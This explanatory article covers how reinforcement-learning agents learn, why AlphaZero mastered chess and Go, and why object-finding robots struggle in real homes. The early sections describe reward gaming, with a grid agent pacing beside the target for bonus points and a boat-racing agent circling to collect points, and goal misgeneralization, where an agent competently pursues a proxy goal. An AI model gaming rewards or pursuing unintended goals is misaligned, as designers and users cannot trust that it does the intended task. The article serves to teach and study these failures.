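# Why reinforcement-learning agents can master Go and chess yet fail at finding an object

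## What reinforcement learning trains, and the ways a trained agent can fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, without being shown the right action. The program tries something, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself so that high scores come more often. Programs trained this way play chess and Go better than any human. Agents trained in much the same way have failed to find a chair in an unfamiliar house, and one ran past the coin it had been rewarded for collecting during training. This contrast applies to agents that learned the task itself by reinforcement. By autumn 2026, general-purpose multimodal models, which take in pictures as well as text, found objects in simulated homes at close to a human tester's rate.

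It is often hard to tell from an agent's behavior whether such a failure comes from the scoring, the new surroundings, or the goal the agent learned. Distinguishing these causes requires a few terms.

### States, actions and returns

The agent is the program that acts, and its environment is everything it acts on. At each step, the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. A chess program receives the whole state, but an agent in a house receives only the view from its camera and must act on that partial observation. Training changes the agent's policy, which is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. In most modern systems, the policy is a neural network that takes in the observation and outputs a probability for each possible action.

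An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a game or a trip through a maze. Since a move that costs something now may pay off later, training tries to make the total reward over the episode large, usually with later rewards discounted. This total is the return:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards, $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ (the discount rate) is a number between 0 and 1.

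Take a grid of four squares by four. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, a target stands in the top right, and the agent can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the target gives +1 and ends the episode; every other step gives −0.1. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used this same reward in mazes of eight squares by eight. The shortest route in the small grid takes six moves, five of them at −0.1 and the last at +1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the return from the start is

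$$-0.1\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561) + 0.9^5 \approx 0.18$$

A route with two wasted moves scores about −0.04, and the score of an agent that never arrives approaches −1. An agent therefore scores higher by arriving, and by arriving soon. The scores contain no description of the route or of what a target is.

### How the reward changes the policy

Many of these agents learn by a policy-gradient method. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation*, teaching material from a company that hosts machine-learning models, sets out the loop: run the policy for an episode, use the episode to estimate which change of the network's weights would raise the return, make a small change in that direction, and start again. In its simplest form the update is

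$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\alpha$ for the size of the step, $G$ for the episode's return and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. The gradient points in the direction that makes that action more likely. A high return therefore pushes up the probability of the actions in the episode, and a low (negative) one pushes it down. Useless moves in a good episode get a push too, but over thousands of episodes the moves that tend to come before high returns win out.

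Raw returns are noisy, so many methods add a second learned function, the critic, which estimates the return to expect from a given state. The policy is called the actor. Suppose the critic's estimate for the start square is −0.3 because the agent has mostly wandered so far. An episode with a return of −0.04 beats that estimate, so its actions become more likely even though the return is negative. Later, when the estimate has risen to 0.18, the same return is below the estimate, so the same actions become less likely. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a widely used actor-critic method. Brown and Young used it, and so did *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which gave the first experimental demonstration of reinforcement-learning agents learning the wrong goals.

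The reward reaches the policy only as numbers attached to actions the agent took in states it encountered. The designers may have written "+1 for reaching the target" in their code, but the network never receives that rule.

### Two goals, one training run

Suppose now that the agent's starting square and the walls change between training episodes, but the target always stands in the top right corner. The designers' reward function gives +1 for stepping onto the target's square. Consider another function that gives +1 for stepping onto the top right square, whether or not the target is there. In training, the two functions give the same reward after every step of every possible route. Two training runs from the same random seed, one with each function, would therefore produce the same returns, critic's estimates and updates, and end with identical weights. Longer training would not teach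 the agent to prefer the target to the corner. Raising the reward for the target from 1 to 100 would not either, since the reward for the corner would rise with it.

So the trained policy may head for the target or for the corner, and it earns full reward in training either way. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, meaning a goal that leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but to different behaviour in some new situations.

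*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument formally, under a weaker condition than identical rewards. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives when, in every training situation, the same policies are optimal for both. It proves that if the environment is ambiguous between the intended objective and a sharply different one, a training method that may output any agent that is fully capable in training may output one that optimises the different objective in new situations. The result shows that this can happen but not how often. It also assumes that the method doesn't favour some capable agents over others, as real training methods do.

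A proxy goal can cause trouble even if it does not match the intended goal perfectly during training. Training never finds exactly the best policy, only one whose return is within a small margin of the best attainable. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that if situations where the two goals conflict are rare enough in training, a policy that always follows the proxy can still fall within that margin.

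When the reward does not determine which goal the agent learns, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, attribute the outcome to chance, such as the network's random starting weights, and to inductive bias, the tendency of a given network and training method to reach some solutions sooner than others. Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is easier to learn, either because it depends on simpler features or because the agent succeeds at it more often. A corner that never moves is plausibly easier to learn than an object the network must first distinguish from its background.

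Some evidence suggests that agents behave fairly consistently, rather than at random, in situations their training didn't cover. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross, and gave most of them a second stage of training with another object. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, testing 276 pairings across 100 episodes each. The training objective has no bearing on that choice. Yet when the researchers fitted a single score to each object for each agent, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach first more often in 89.73% of the pairings held back from the fitting, compared with 50% expected by chance. How far this finding extends beyond small mazes with coloured shapes is an open question.

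### When use differs from training

Moving the target is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent trained in and those it faces in use. Some shift is nearly unavoidable, since no designer can train an agent in every house, but it often does no harm.

Langosco and colleagues describe three policies that would solve a simpler maze equally well if the start and the target stayed in the same places throughout training. The first follows a memorised route from start to target and acts at random anywhere else. The second goes to the target's original square from any position. The third goes to the target itself. If the start moves, the memorised route no longer helps, but the other two policies still reach the target. If the target moves, only the third policy still works.

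The policy with the memorised route suffers a capability failure, meaning that it no longer acts competently in the new situation. Such failures are easy to provoke. When Shah and colleagues turned the view of an agent that navigated a three-dimensional landscape well upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrate the same kind of failure with an agent that sees the game with altered contrast.

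The policy that walks to the old target square fails differently. It still finds its way around whatever walls it meets, but the target is no longer where it goes. This is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though the training reward was correct. Langosco and colleagues list varied training environments among its preconditions, because without variety an agent tends to memorise action sequences and has no robust skill to apply to the wrong goal. Varying the start square and the walls during training cures the capability failure, but it doesn't stop the agent from learning to head for the corner where the target was.

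Goal misgeneralization is sometimes confused with capability failure. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a case study of an agent that was trained on a small grid with the target always in the top right corner and a patch of lava also in a fixed place. When the target or the lava was moved, the agent got stuck. The study presents this as goal misgeneralization, but getting stuck is a capability failure unless the agent stops in the corner where the target used to be.

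### Where the fault lies

Both of these failures can occur even when the reward scores every situation as the designers would wish. Another failure, reward misspecification, occurs when the reward gives high scores to behaviour the designers did not want. Suppose the designers of the four-by-four grid try to help the agent by replacing the −0.1 with +0.5 whenever it arrives on a square next to the target. From such a square, one more step brings +1 and ends the episode. Repeatedly stepping away and back brings −0.1, +0.5, −0.1, +0.5 and so on, which adds up to about 1.84 in a long episode with $\gamma = 0.9$. The best policy is therefore to keep moving back and forth near the target without ever reaching it. This failure can happen without any distribution shift, and even when training finds the best policy for the reward. A well-known case is a boat-racing agent that drove in circles to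 collect points.

There are thus three places to look when an agent fails: the reward, the match between training and use, and the goal that the policy learned. They are not three separate boxes, since a wrongly learned goal stays invisible until some shift exposes it. In the grid the outcomes look like this:

| Outcome | What the agent does | Competent? | Return under the training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
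| Intended behaviour | Walks to the target wherever it stands | Yes | High |
| Reward misspecification | Paces beside the target and collects the bonus | Yes | High |
| Capability failure | Wanders or gets stuck once the maze changes | No | Low |
| Goal misgeneralization | Walks to the corner where the target used to stand | Yes | Low |

A low return does not identify the fault. The agent that gets stuck and the agent that waits in the empty corner both end up near −1, so someone has to watch them to tell the failures apart. A high return does not show whether the agent learned the behaviour the designers wanted or one they rewarded by accident. The two low-scoring failures also differ in how dangerous they are in general. Langosco and colleagues argue that an incapable agent risks only accidents, whereas one that competently pursues a wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad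 states.

The distinction between a misspecified reward and a misgeneralized goal is less clear than it looks in the table. Suppose the designers, knowing that the target never moved in training, had coded the reward as +1 for reaching the top right square. Training would have produced the identical agent, and that agent would later walk to the same empty corner. But it would now score highly for doing so, and the fault would count as misspecification. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two faults by whether the unintended behaviour scores well on the reward function, as it does under misspecification, or badly, as it does under misgeneralization. Identifying the fault therefore requires knowing what reward the function would have given in a situation that never came up in training, which can't be determined from the agent alone.

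The word "goal" likewise describes an agent's behaviour, without implying that the agent has an inner wish. Shah and colleagues call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if the model can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well, whether or not the network represents that goal. Brown and Young use "preferences" to mean how often an agent reaches one object before another. Langosco and colleagues also use "goal-directed" to describe behaviour, and have a formal test for it.

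A purely behavioural definition of a wrong goal would include an agent that walks to the empty corner because its network never learned to recognise the target, and it is not obvious that this failure should count. Shah and colleagues therefore add the condition that the agent must also be capable of the intended task in the new situation. They provisionally take this to mean that it could learn to do the task well with little further training compared with learning it from scratch. If the agent goes to the target after training on a handful of mazes with the target moved, it already had the skill but was pursuing the wrong goal. If it needs as much training as an untrained network would, they would call it a capability failure.

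## AlphaZero: why chess and Go suit reinforcement learning

Every failure described so far can occur on a grid of sixteen squares. Go has 361 points and vastly more possible positions, yet in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program trained partly by reinforcement learning, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players, by four games to one. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), specialists had thought that even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away.

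AlphaGo first learned to imitate human experts and then improved by self-play, in which a program generates its own training data by playing copies of itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used self-play alone. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that after three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. The researchers also trained a second network of the same design to imitate human players. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was the stronger player within 24 hours of training.

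AlphaZero extends the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), a preprint, first described it. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) followed in the journal *Science*.

### The network

AlphaZero has a single neural network with weights $\theta$. It takes in a board position $s$ and produces two outputs:

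$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The first, $\mathbf{p}$, is a list of probabilities, one for each move. The second, $v$, estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is, on a scale from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win). So $\mathbf{p}$ is a policy, and $v$ serves as the critic.

In chess, the input is a stack of 119 8×8 grids. Most of them mark where each kind of piece stands, now and in the seven preceding positions, and the rest hold facts such as whether castling is still legal. The output has 4,672 entries, one for each way of moving a piece from one square to another. The program sets the entries for illegal moves to zero and rescales the others. Go needs only 362 entries, one for each point on the board and one for passing.

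### The search

The network plays much better with search than without it. In AlphaGo Zero, a player that always made the move the network rated highest had a rating of 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The same network with search reached 5,185.

The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. The current position is the root of a tree, each branch is a move, and each simulation follows one line of play from the root to a position not yet in the tree. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move of its training games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a simulation into four phases: selecting moves down the tree, expanding the tree with a new position, evaluating that position with the network, and backing the value up along the path.

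Selection relies on three numbers stored for every move $a$ in every position $s$ of the tree. $N(s,a)$ counts how often simulations have taken the move, $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions they reached through it, and $P(s,a)$ is the probability that the network gave it at first sight. The simulation takes the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + C(s)\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

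where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the position. $Q$ favours moves that have turned out well so far. The rest is an exploration bonus. $P$ makes it larger for moves that look promising to the network, and the denominator shrinks it each time a simulation tries the move. The square root in the numerator slowly raises the bonus of moves that the search has neglected. The factor $C(s)$ sets the overall weight of exploration. Straka (2024), in *UCB, Monte Carlo Tree Search, AlphaZero*, gives it as

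$$C(s) = \ln\frac{1+N(s)+19652}{19652} + 1.25$$

which hardly changes during a search: it starts at 1.25 and reaches about 1.29 after 800 visits.

The formula modifies UCB1, a standard rule for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. In UCB1, the bonus grows with the square root of the logarithm of the visits. AlphaZero's bonus grows faster, and *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) calls it a heuristic. Straka adds that the developers never explained the change and published no experiments to support the two constants.

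### One search step in numbers

Suppose a position has three legal moves and 16 simulations have gone through it. Then $\sqrt{N(s)} = 4$ and $C(s) \approx 1.25$, so each move's bonus is about $5P/(1+N)$.

| Move | $P$ | $N$ | $Q$ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

The next simulation takes B, although the network gave A twice the probability. It then applies the same rule to the opponent's replies, and so on down the tree until it reaches a new position. There the network produces a value, $v$, and move probabilities, which become the $P$ values of the new branches. Since $v$ scores the position for the player whose turn it is, the program flips its sign at alternate levels on the way back up.

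If the value that reaches the top is +0.40 for the player choosing between A, B and C, the sum of B's values rises from 0.80 over five visits to 1.20 over six, and $Q$ rises to 0.20. B's total is then 0.42 against 0.38 for A, so the next simulation takes B again. If the value were −0.50 instead, $Q$ would drop to 0.05 and B's total to 0.27, and the next simulation would go back to A.

At the end of the search, the program turns the visit counts into move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. If it stopped here, after 17 simulations, the counts of 10, 6 and 1 would give 0.59, 0.35 and 0.06. The network's original probabilities were 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, so the search has moved some probability from C to B. During training, the program also mixes random noise into the $P$ values at the root so that it sometimes tries moves to which the network gave very low probabilities.

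### Learning from self-play

The program plays both sides of each training game, running a search before every move and then picking a move according to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. When the game ends, the rules give the result $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1. Each position in the game becomes a training example with two targets, the search probabilities and the final result from the viewpoint of the player to move. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss

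$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. If the network gives the example position a value of 0.10 and the player goes on to win, this term is $(1 - 0.10)^2 = 0.81$, and training pushes the value up. The second term is smallest when $\mathbf{p}$ equals $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, so training moves the probability of B from 0.30 towards 0.35. The last term keeps the weights small, which discourages the network from memorising particular games.

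This differs from the simple policy-gradient update, in which winning a game makes every move the agent played more likely, including blunders. AlphaZero instead trains its move probabilities to match the output of its search, which has compared the alternatives in that position. The result of the game directly trains only the value estimate. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better targets to imitate.

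### Scale and results

Silver and colleagues trained separate copies of AlphaZero for chess, shogi and Go, each for 700,000 steps with 4,096 positions per step. In the 2018 version, 5,000 of Google's tensor processing units (chips designed for neural networks) played the training games and 16 newer ones trained the network. The researchers tested AlphaZero against Stockfish and Elmo, world-champion programs in chess and shogi, and against AlphaGo Zero in Go.

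| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | Won 91.2% of games |
| Go | 13 days | 21 million in an earlier 34-hour run | AlphaGo Zero | Won 61% of games |

The numbers of training games come from the preprint, and the training times and match results come from the *Science* paper. In the preprint's 100-game chess match, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72, with a fixed time of one minute per move. For the later match, Silver and colleagues gave each side three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. They also added matches against a newer version of Stockfish and a Stockfish with a strong opening book, and AlphaZero won them all. The Go result is less impressive than it looks because the opponent was a version of AlphaGo Zero trained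 for about three days, not the stronger version trained for 40.

AlphaZero needed far more experience to learn chess than "nine hours" suggests. Five thousand chips generated about 1,360 games per second, and in nine hours they did as much work as one chip would do in five years. Someone who played ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many games as AlphaZero played in those nine hours.

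During a match, AlphaZero searched only about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. Silver and colleagues suggest that the network directs the search to the few lines that matter. In the 2017 preprint, they also suggest that AlphaZero benefits from averaging over many positions, because the network's errors tend to cancel out. Conventional chess programs instead assume best play by both sides, so a single badly misjudged position can decide the evaluation of a whole line.

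### What the method takes from the games

AlphaZero had no human games to learn from, but it had a perfect simulator. It uses the rules of chess to calculate the position after each simulated move, recognise the end of a game and score the result. The simulated position is therefore as accurate after twenty moves as after one. If a model of the world were right 99% of the time at each step, with independent errors, it would get all twenty steps of a plan right only about 82% of the time. An exact simulator also removes one source of distribution shift, which an agent trained in a simulated kitchen would face when it moved to a real kitchen that differed from the simulation.

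MuZero, a later DeepMind program, shows how much search loses when a program must learn its own model of what follows from each action instead of being given the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. Search can therefore work without a supplied simulator, at least in worlds as regular as a board game, though the real rules still governed all of MuZero's training games. MuZero also set new records on Atari video games, but extra search helped much less there than in Go, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations. The researchers suspect that the learned model was less accurate. Such errors come from not having the rules, and they matter more the further ahead a program has to plan.

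The reward in these games is also exactly what the designers want, because an agent can score +1 only by winning. Most tasks outside games have no rules that define success, so someone has to write a stand-in, like the +0.5 for standing next to the target, and the agent may learn to collect that reward without completing the task. Even Go needed a small adjustment, because human scoring rules don't give a clear result when a game stops before the players have settled their borders. Silver and colleagues therefore trained AlphaGo Zero under a different scoring rule from the one they used in matches.

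The agent that learned to walk to the corner also had a correct reward, so a correct reward alone can't explain the success in Go and chess. Capturing stones is a plausible proxy goal in Go, and after three hours of training AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. But a greedy capture often loses the game, and self-play produced many such losses, each giving the greedy side a reward of −1. By 70 hours the program was playing balanced games with several battles going on at once. AlphaZero likewise gave up chess pieces for long-term advantage. In the grid, by contrast, going to the corner was never worse during training than going to the target.

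In chess and Go, both players see the whole board. Some rules also depend on earlier moves, such as castling in chess and the ban on certain repetitions in Go, so the designers added a few grids to the input to supply that information. In poker, the best move depends on cards the player can't see, so the search has no single known position to start from. Silver and colleagues describe their method as most directly applicable to two-player games of perfect information in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and Schrittwieser and colleagues note that MuZero does not directly address poker. Other programs have beaten champion poker players, so hidden information calls for different methods but doesn't rule out success. In an unfamiliar house, walls hide most of the state from an agent, so it has to remember where it has been and guess at what it hasn't yet seen.

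The list of legal moves is short enough for the search to store a count for each one. A robot arm that can turn each joint by any angle has infinitely many actions. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) adapts MuZero to such cases by searching over a sample of the possible actions and adjusting the $P$ values in the selection formula to account for the sampling. The search then cannot choose an action missing from the sample. The number of possible actions does little to explain failures at finding objects, however, since agents in simulated homes typically choose among only a handful, such as stepping forward, turning and stopping.

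Losing a game does no damage, and the next one starts from a fresh board. The search also relies on resets, returning to the current position 800 times before each move. A physical robot can't reset its surroundings instantly. If each attempt took one minute, 44 million attempts would take one robot about 84 years, not counting the time to put everything back in place or repair what it broke. Researchers therefore train robots in simulators, which makes resets easy again but brings back the mismatch between the simulated world and the real one.

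Finally, self-play supplies an opponent that is always about as good as the learner. A beginner who faced only champions would lose every game, and the results would give almost no information about which moves were better. In Go, where one side always wins, even the first random games produce as many wins as losses. As the network improves, so does its opponent, so the problems get harder without anyone designing them. AlphaGo Zero used a new network for self-play only if it beat the old one in more than 55% of games; AlphaZero always used the latest network. By contrast, an agent that wanders at random through a large building may never find the target, and the building gets no harder as the agent improves, so its designers have to create the sequence of easier and harder tasks themselves.

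Self-play trains a program only on the games its copies happen to play against each other, so an opponent can still steer strong Go programs such as KataGo into losing positions. Ratings based on self-play can mislead for a similar reason. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against human professionals in their Elo calculation because the ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high.

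### Moravec's observation

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could reach an adult's level at board games fairly easily but could not come close to a one-year-old's perception and movement. People often shorten this to the rule that what is hard for humans is easy for machines, and the reverse. Moravec argued that natural selection has refined seeing and walking for so long that they feel effortless, whereas abstract reasoning evolved recently and feels like work.

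The contrast between Go and the house fits the rule, but other cases don't. Chess and Go both take people years to master, yet the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, 19 years before AlphaGo beat Lee, and for much of that time Go programs played no better than strong amateurs. Neither difficulty for humans nor the list of favourable properties explains this gap, because Go had all of those properties throughout. Earlier programs lacked a good way to judge a Go position, which deep networks and a great deal of hardware eventually provided. The properties make a game learnable only if the network can represent good play. Nim, a game of taking counters from heaps, has every property on the list and a perfect strategy that takes a few lines of arithmetic, yet *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) found that AlphaZero-style training deteriorates as the board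 grows.

The list explains the other half of the rule better. Finding a chair in a simulated house offers easy resets, few actions and a clear test of success, just as chess does. But the agent lacks a view of the whole state, an exact model of this particular house in which to plan ahead, and an opponent that provides problems of the right difficulty. None of these affects how easily a person finds a chair. Moravec's evolutionary account explains why people misjudge which tasks are difficult, but it doesn't identify which ones a given training method can learn. The difficulty for machines can also change while the task stays the same, as it did when general-purpose multimodal models came close to a human tester at finding objects in simulated homes.

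## Finding an object in an unfamiliar home

Object-goal navigation is the task of finding an object of a named kind in an unfamiliar building and stopping near it. The agent starts at a random spot, receives a word such as "chair" or "toilet", and must use its camera images to decide where to go. Most research on the task uses simulators such as Habitat, where agents move through three-dimensional scans of real buildings. For *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022), Gervet, Chintala and colleagues also tested their agents on a robot in six real homes, and some of the scores differed drastically from those in simulation.

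### The task and its scores

At each step, the agent in these tests receives a colour image, a depth image that gives the distance to each visible surface, and an estimate of its own position. It can move forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees left or right, or stop. The named object is a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed. An episode succeeds if the agent stops within 1 m of any object of that kind. It fails if the agent stops anywhere else, has not stopped after 500 steps, or collides more than 20 times.

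The success rate treats a direct walk and a long ramble alike, so researchers usually report a second measure as well, success weighted by path length (SPL):

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\,\ell_i)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of episodes, and $S_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed. The shortest walkable path from the start to the nearest suitable object has length $\ell_i$, and the path the agent took has length $p_i$.

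In one of the real homes, the robot looked for a couch 8.1 m away under three different programs. With the first, it travelled about 10.9 m and scored 8.1/10.9 ≈ 0.74. With the second, it detoured through the kitchen, travelled about 24.5 m and scored 0.33. With the third, it collided too often and scored 0. Over ten episodes in that home, the robot reached its object three times with the third program, scoring 0.76, 0.99 and 0.51. That gave the program a success rate of 30% and an SPL of 2.26/10 ≈ 0.23.

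SPL measures efficiency by distance travelled, so turning on the spot doesn't lower the score. Only someone who already knew the house could be sure of taking the shortest path, so even an excellent searcher will usually score well below 1.

### What a house demands that a board does not

AlphaZero's input labels each chess piece, but a navigating agent sees a chair as a patch of coloured pixels, which looks different from behind, in poor light or when a table half hides the chair. The agent has to recognise the chair before any of its other skills are useful.

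The agent also has to search for the object. Someone looking for the toilet in a friend's house tries the corridor with the bedrooms before the kitchen, because houses tend to resemble one another. An agent can learn such regularities too, which can save it a lot of walking. In one of the real-home episodes, a program that had learned them found the toilet in 74 steps, while a program that always walked to the nearest unexplored spot had not found it after 200.

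That robot's camera covers 42 degrees, less than an eighth of a full circle, so most of what the agent could know about the house comes from earlier views. An agent without memory may keep going back to rooms it has already searched. In chess, the current board shows almost everything that matters.

The agent must also decide when to stop, and if it stops in the wrong place, the episode ends. The rules of chess determine when the game is over, but nothing in the house confirms that the object ahead is a chair or that it is less than 1 m away.

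Training material is scarcer, too. Self-play produces new positions for free, whereas somebody has to scan each new house, which takes a few hours.

### Being told where to go

Point-goal navigation, a simpler task, helps show which of these demands causes the trouble. The agent receives the coordinates of its destination, so it always has the distance and direction to it. It still sees only what is in front of its camera and has to find a way around walls and furniture. But it doesn't need to recognise anything or choose which room to search, and it can stop when the remaining distance is close to zero.

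Reinforcement learning nearly solved point-goal navigation in simulation. Wijmans and colleagues (2019) trained an agent for this task with a version of PPO that spreads the work over many processors. Gervet and colleagues estimate that such training takes billions of camera frames, equivalent to 80 years of walking. Reinforcement learning can therefore handle a partial view of an unknown building, provided that the agent is given the location of its destination and gets an enormous amount of practice.

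*Memory Over Maps* (Zhou, Yap and colleagues, 2026) used a ready-made policy of this kind to reach named objects. The system searches images from an earlier scan of the building, calculates the object's position, and passes the coordinates to the policy. On HM3D, a benchmark made of scanned buildings, it succeeded in 76.7% of episodes with an SPL of 0.51. Uni-NaVid, the strongest trained policy in the comparison, had to search for the object and reached 73.7% with an SPL of 0.37. Knowing the location in advance made the routes much more direct but added only three points to the success rate. The remaining failures probably come more from misjudged positions, bad stops and faulty labels than from looking in the wrong room.

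An agent also gets useful rewards less easily when searching for an object than when playing Go or chess. The simplest reward for the search is sparse, with +1 for a successful stop and 0 for everything else. An untrained agent will almost never stop next to the right object, so nearly all its returns are 0, and the simple policy-gradient update does not change the weights after such episodes. This is one reason many navigation policies learn from human examples first and use reinforcement learning only for fine-tuning.

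A distance-based reward gives the agent something to learn from at every step:

$$r_t = d_{t-1} - d_t$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the nearest suitable object after step $t$. Suppose an agent starts 8 m from a chair, wanders off until it is 10 m away, and finally stops 1 m from it. It loses 2 on the way out and gains 9 on the way back, a total of 7, the same as for a direct walk. Without discounting, the intermediate distances always cancel, so pacing back and forth earns nothing. The +0.5 bonus for standing next to the target in the small grid had no such protection.

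This reward requires the designers to know where every object is, which is easy in a simulator but hard elsewhere. It also penalizes sensible guesses that turn out to be wrong. An agent looking for a bed loses reward when it walks down a corridor that happens to lead to a study. Over many houses, though, the agent earns more reward by taking the kinds of corridor that tend to lead to beds, and it needs to learn regularities like this.

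### Three programs in six homes

Gervet and colleagues compared three ways of making a robot find objects. They tested all three on Stretch, a light wheeled robot with a colour and depth camera.

The classical program builds a map as it goes. A recognition network marks the objects in each image, and the program uses the depth image to place them on a floor plan divided into 5 cm squares. It heads for the nearest boundary between explored and unexplored space until an object of the right kind appears on the map, then plans a path to that object. It explores the same way whether it is looking for a bed or a television.

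The modular program has the same map and planner, but a learned policy decides where to explore. Every 25 steps, this policy uses the map and the object's name to pick a point to walk towards. The researchers took the policy from earlier work, where it was trained by reinforcement learning with the distance-based reward.

The end-to-end program uses a single network to map raw sensor input directly to actions, without an explicit map or planner. The network receives colour and depth images, plus the output of a separate recognition network. A recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next, serves as its memory. Full training began with imitation of 80,000 human demonstrations in the simulator, about 20 million actions, and continued with 150 million steps of reinforcement learning under the sparse reward.

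The researchers ran each program for 60 episodes in six unfamiliar homes, with a limit of 200 steps instead of 500. The simulated results come from 1,093 episodes in 20 scanned homes.

| Program | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

The simulated scores gave little reason to prefer one program over another. In the real homes, the modular program beat the classical one by six episodes out of 60, which could be luck, but both beat the end-to-end program by far too much for luck to explain.

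The 77% and 23% in the last row, however, belong to different policies. The policy with the best simulated score, 77%, failed all ten of its episodes in a real home, so the researchers tested a different version in all six homes. That version, which had learned by imitation alone, fell from 48% in simulation to 23% in the real homes.

The results in the six homes complicate the usual lesson about reinforcement learning, because the end-to-end policy that failed there was trained without it, while the modular program that did best used a component trained with it. The important difference between the two is their input. The modular program's exploration policy receives a floor plan with labelled objects, which looks much the same whether the house is real or scanned, while the end-to-end network receives camera images, which differ between real and scanned houses.

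The modular program did better in real homes than in simulation partly because of defects in the simulator. In simulation, 10.1% of episodes failed because the program misidentified objects, often where the scan was too poor to make them recognisable, and another 5.5% failed because flaws in the scanned geometry left passages too narrow to plan through. In the real homes, the program failed six times, but never because it misidentified an object. Five of those failures came from the depth sensor. For example, noise closed off a doorway on the map, and a mirror produced a second bed. The simulator provides perfect depth readings, so tests in simulation could not have revealed these failures.

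The 81% also includes 157 episodes that the automatic scorer had marked as failures. The researchers counted them as successes because the agent had reached an object of the right kind that nobody had labelled. Without that correction, the modular program's simulated score is 67%.

### The best policy in simulation, the worst in the home

To choose an end-to-end policy for the six homes, the researchers trained four versions and tested them in one home. They also scanned that home into the simulator and ran the same ten episodes there, with the same starting points and targets.

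| Policy | Camera settings in training | Images used to train the recognition network | Policy training | Simulated benchmark | Simulated copy of the home | Real home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benchmark's | Simulated | Imitation, then reinforcement | 77% | 80% | 0% |
| 2 | Robot's | Simulated | Imitation, then reinforcement | 71% | 70% | 0% |
| 3 | Robot's | Real | Imitation, then reinforcement | 61% | 60% | 10% |
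| 4 | Robot's | Real | Imitation only | 48% | 50% | 30% |

Policy 1 succeeded in eight of ten episodes in the copy of the home and in none in the original, although both had the same rooms and furniture. The failure must therefore come from differences in the images, the depth readings, the camera and the way the robot moved, rather than from the home being harder than the benchmark.

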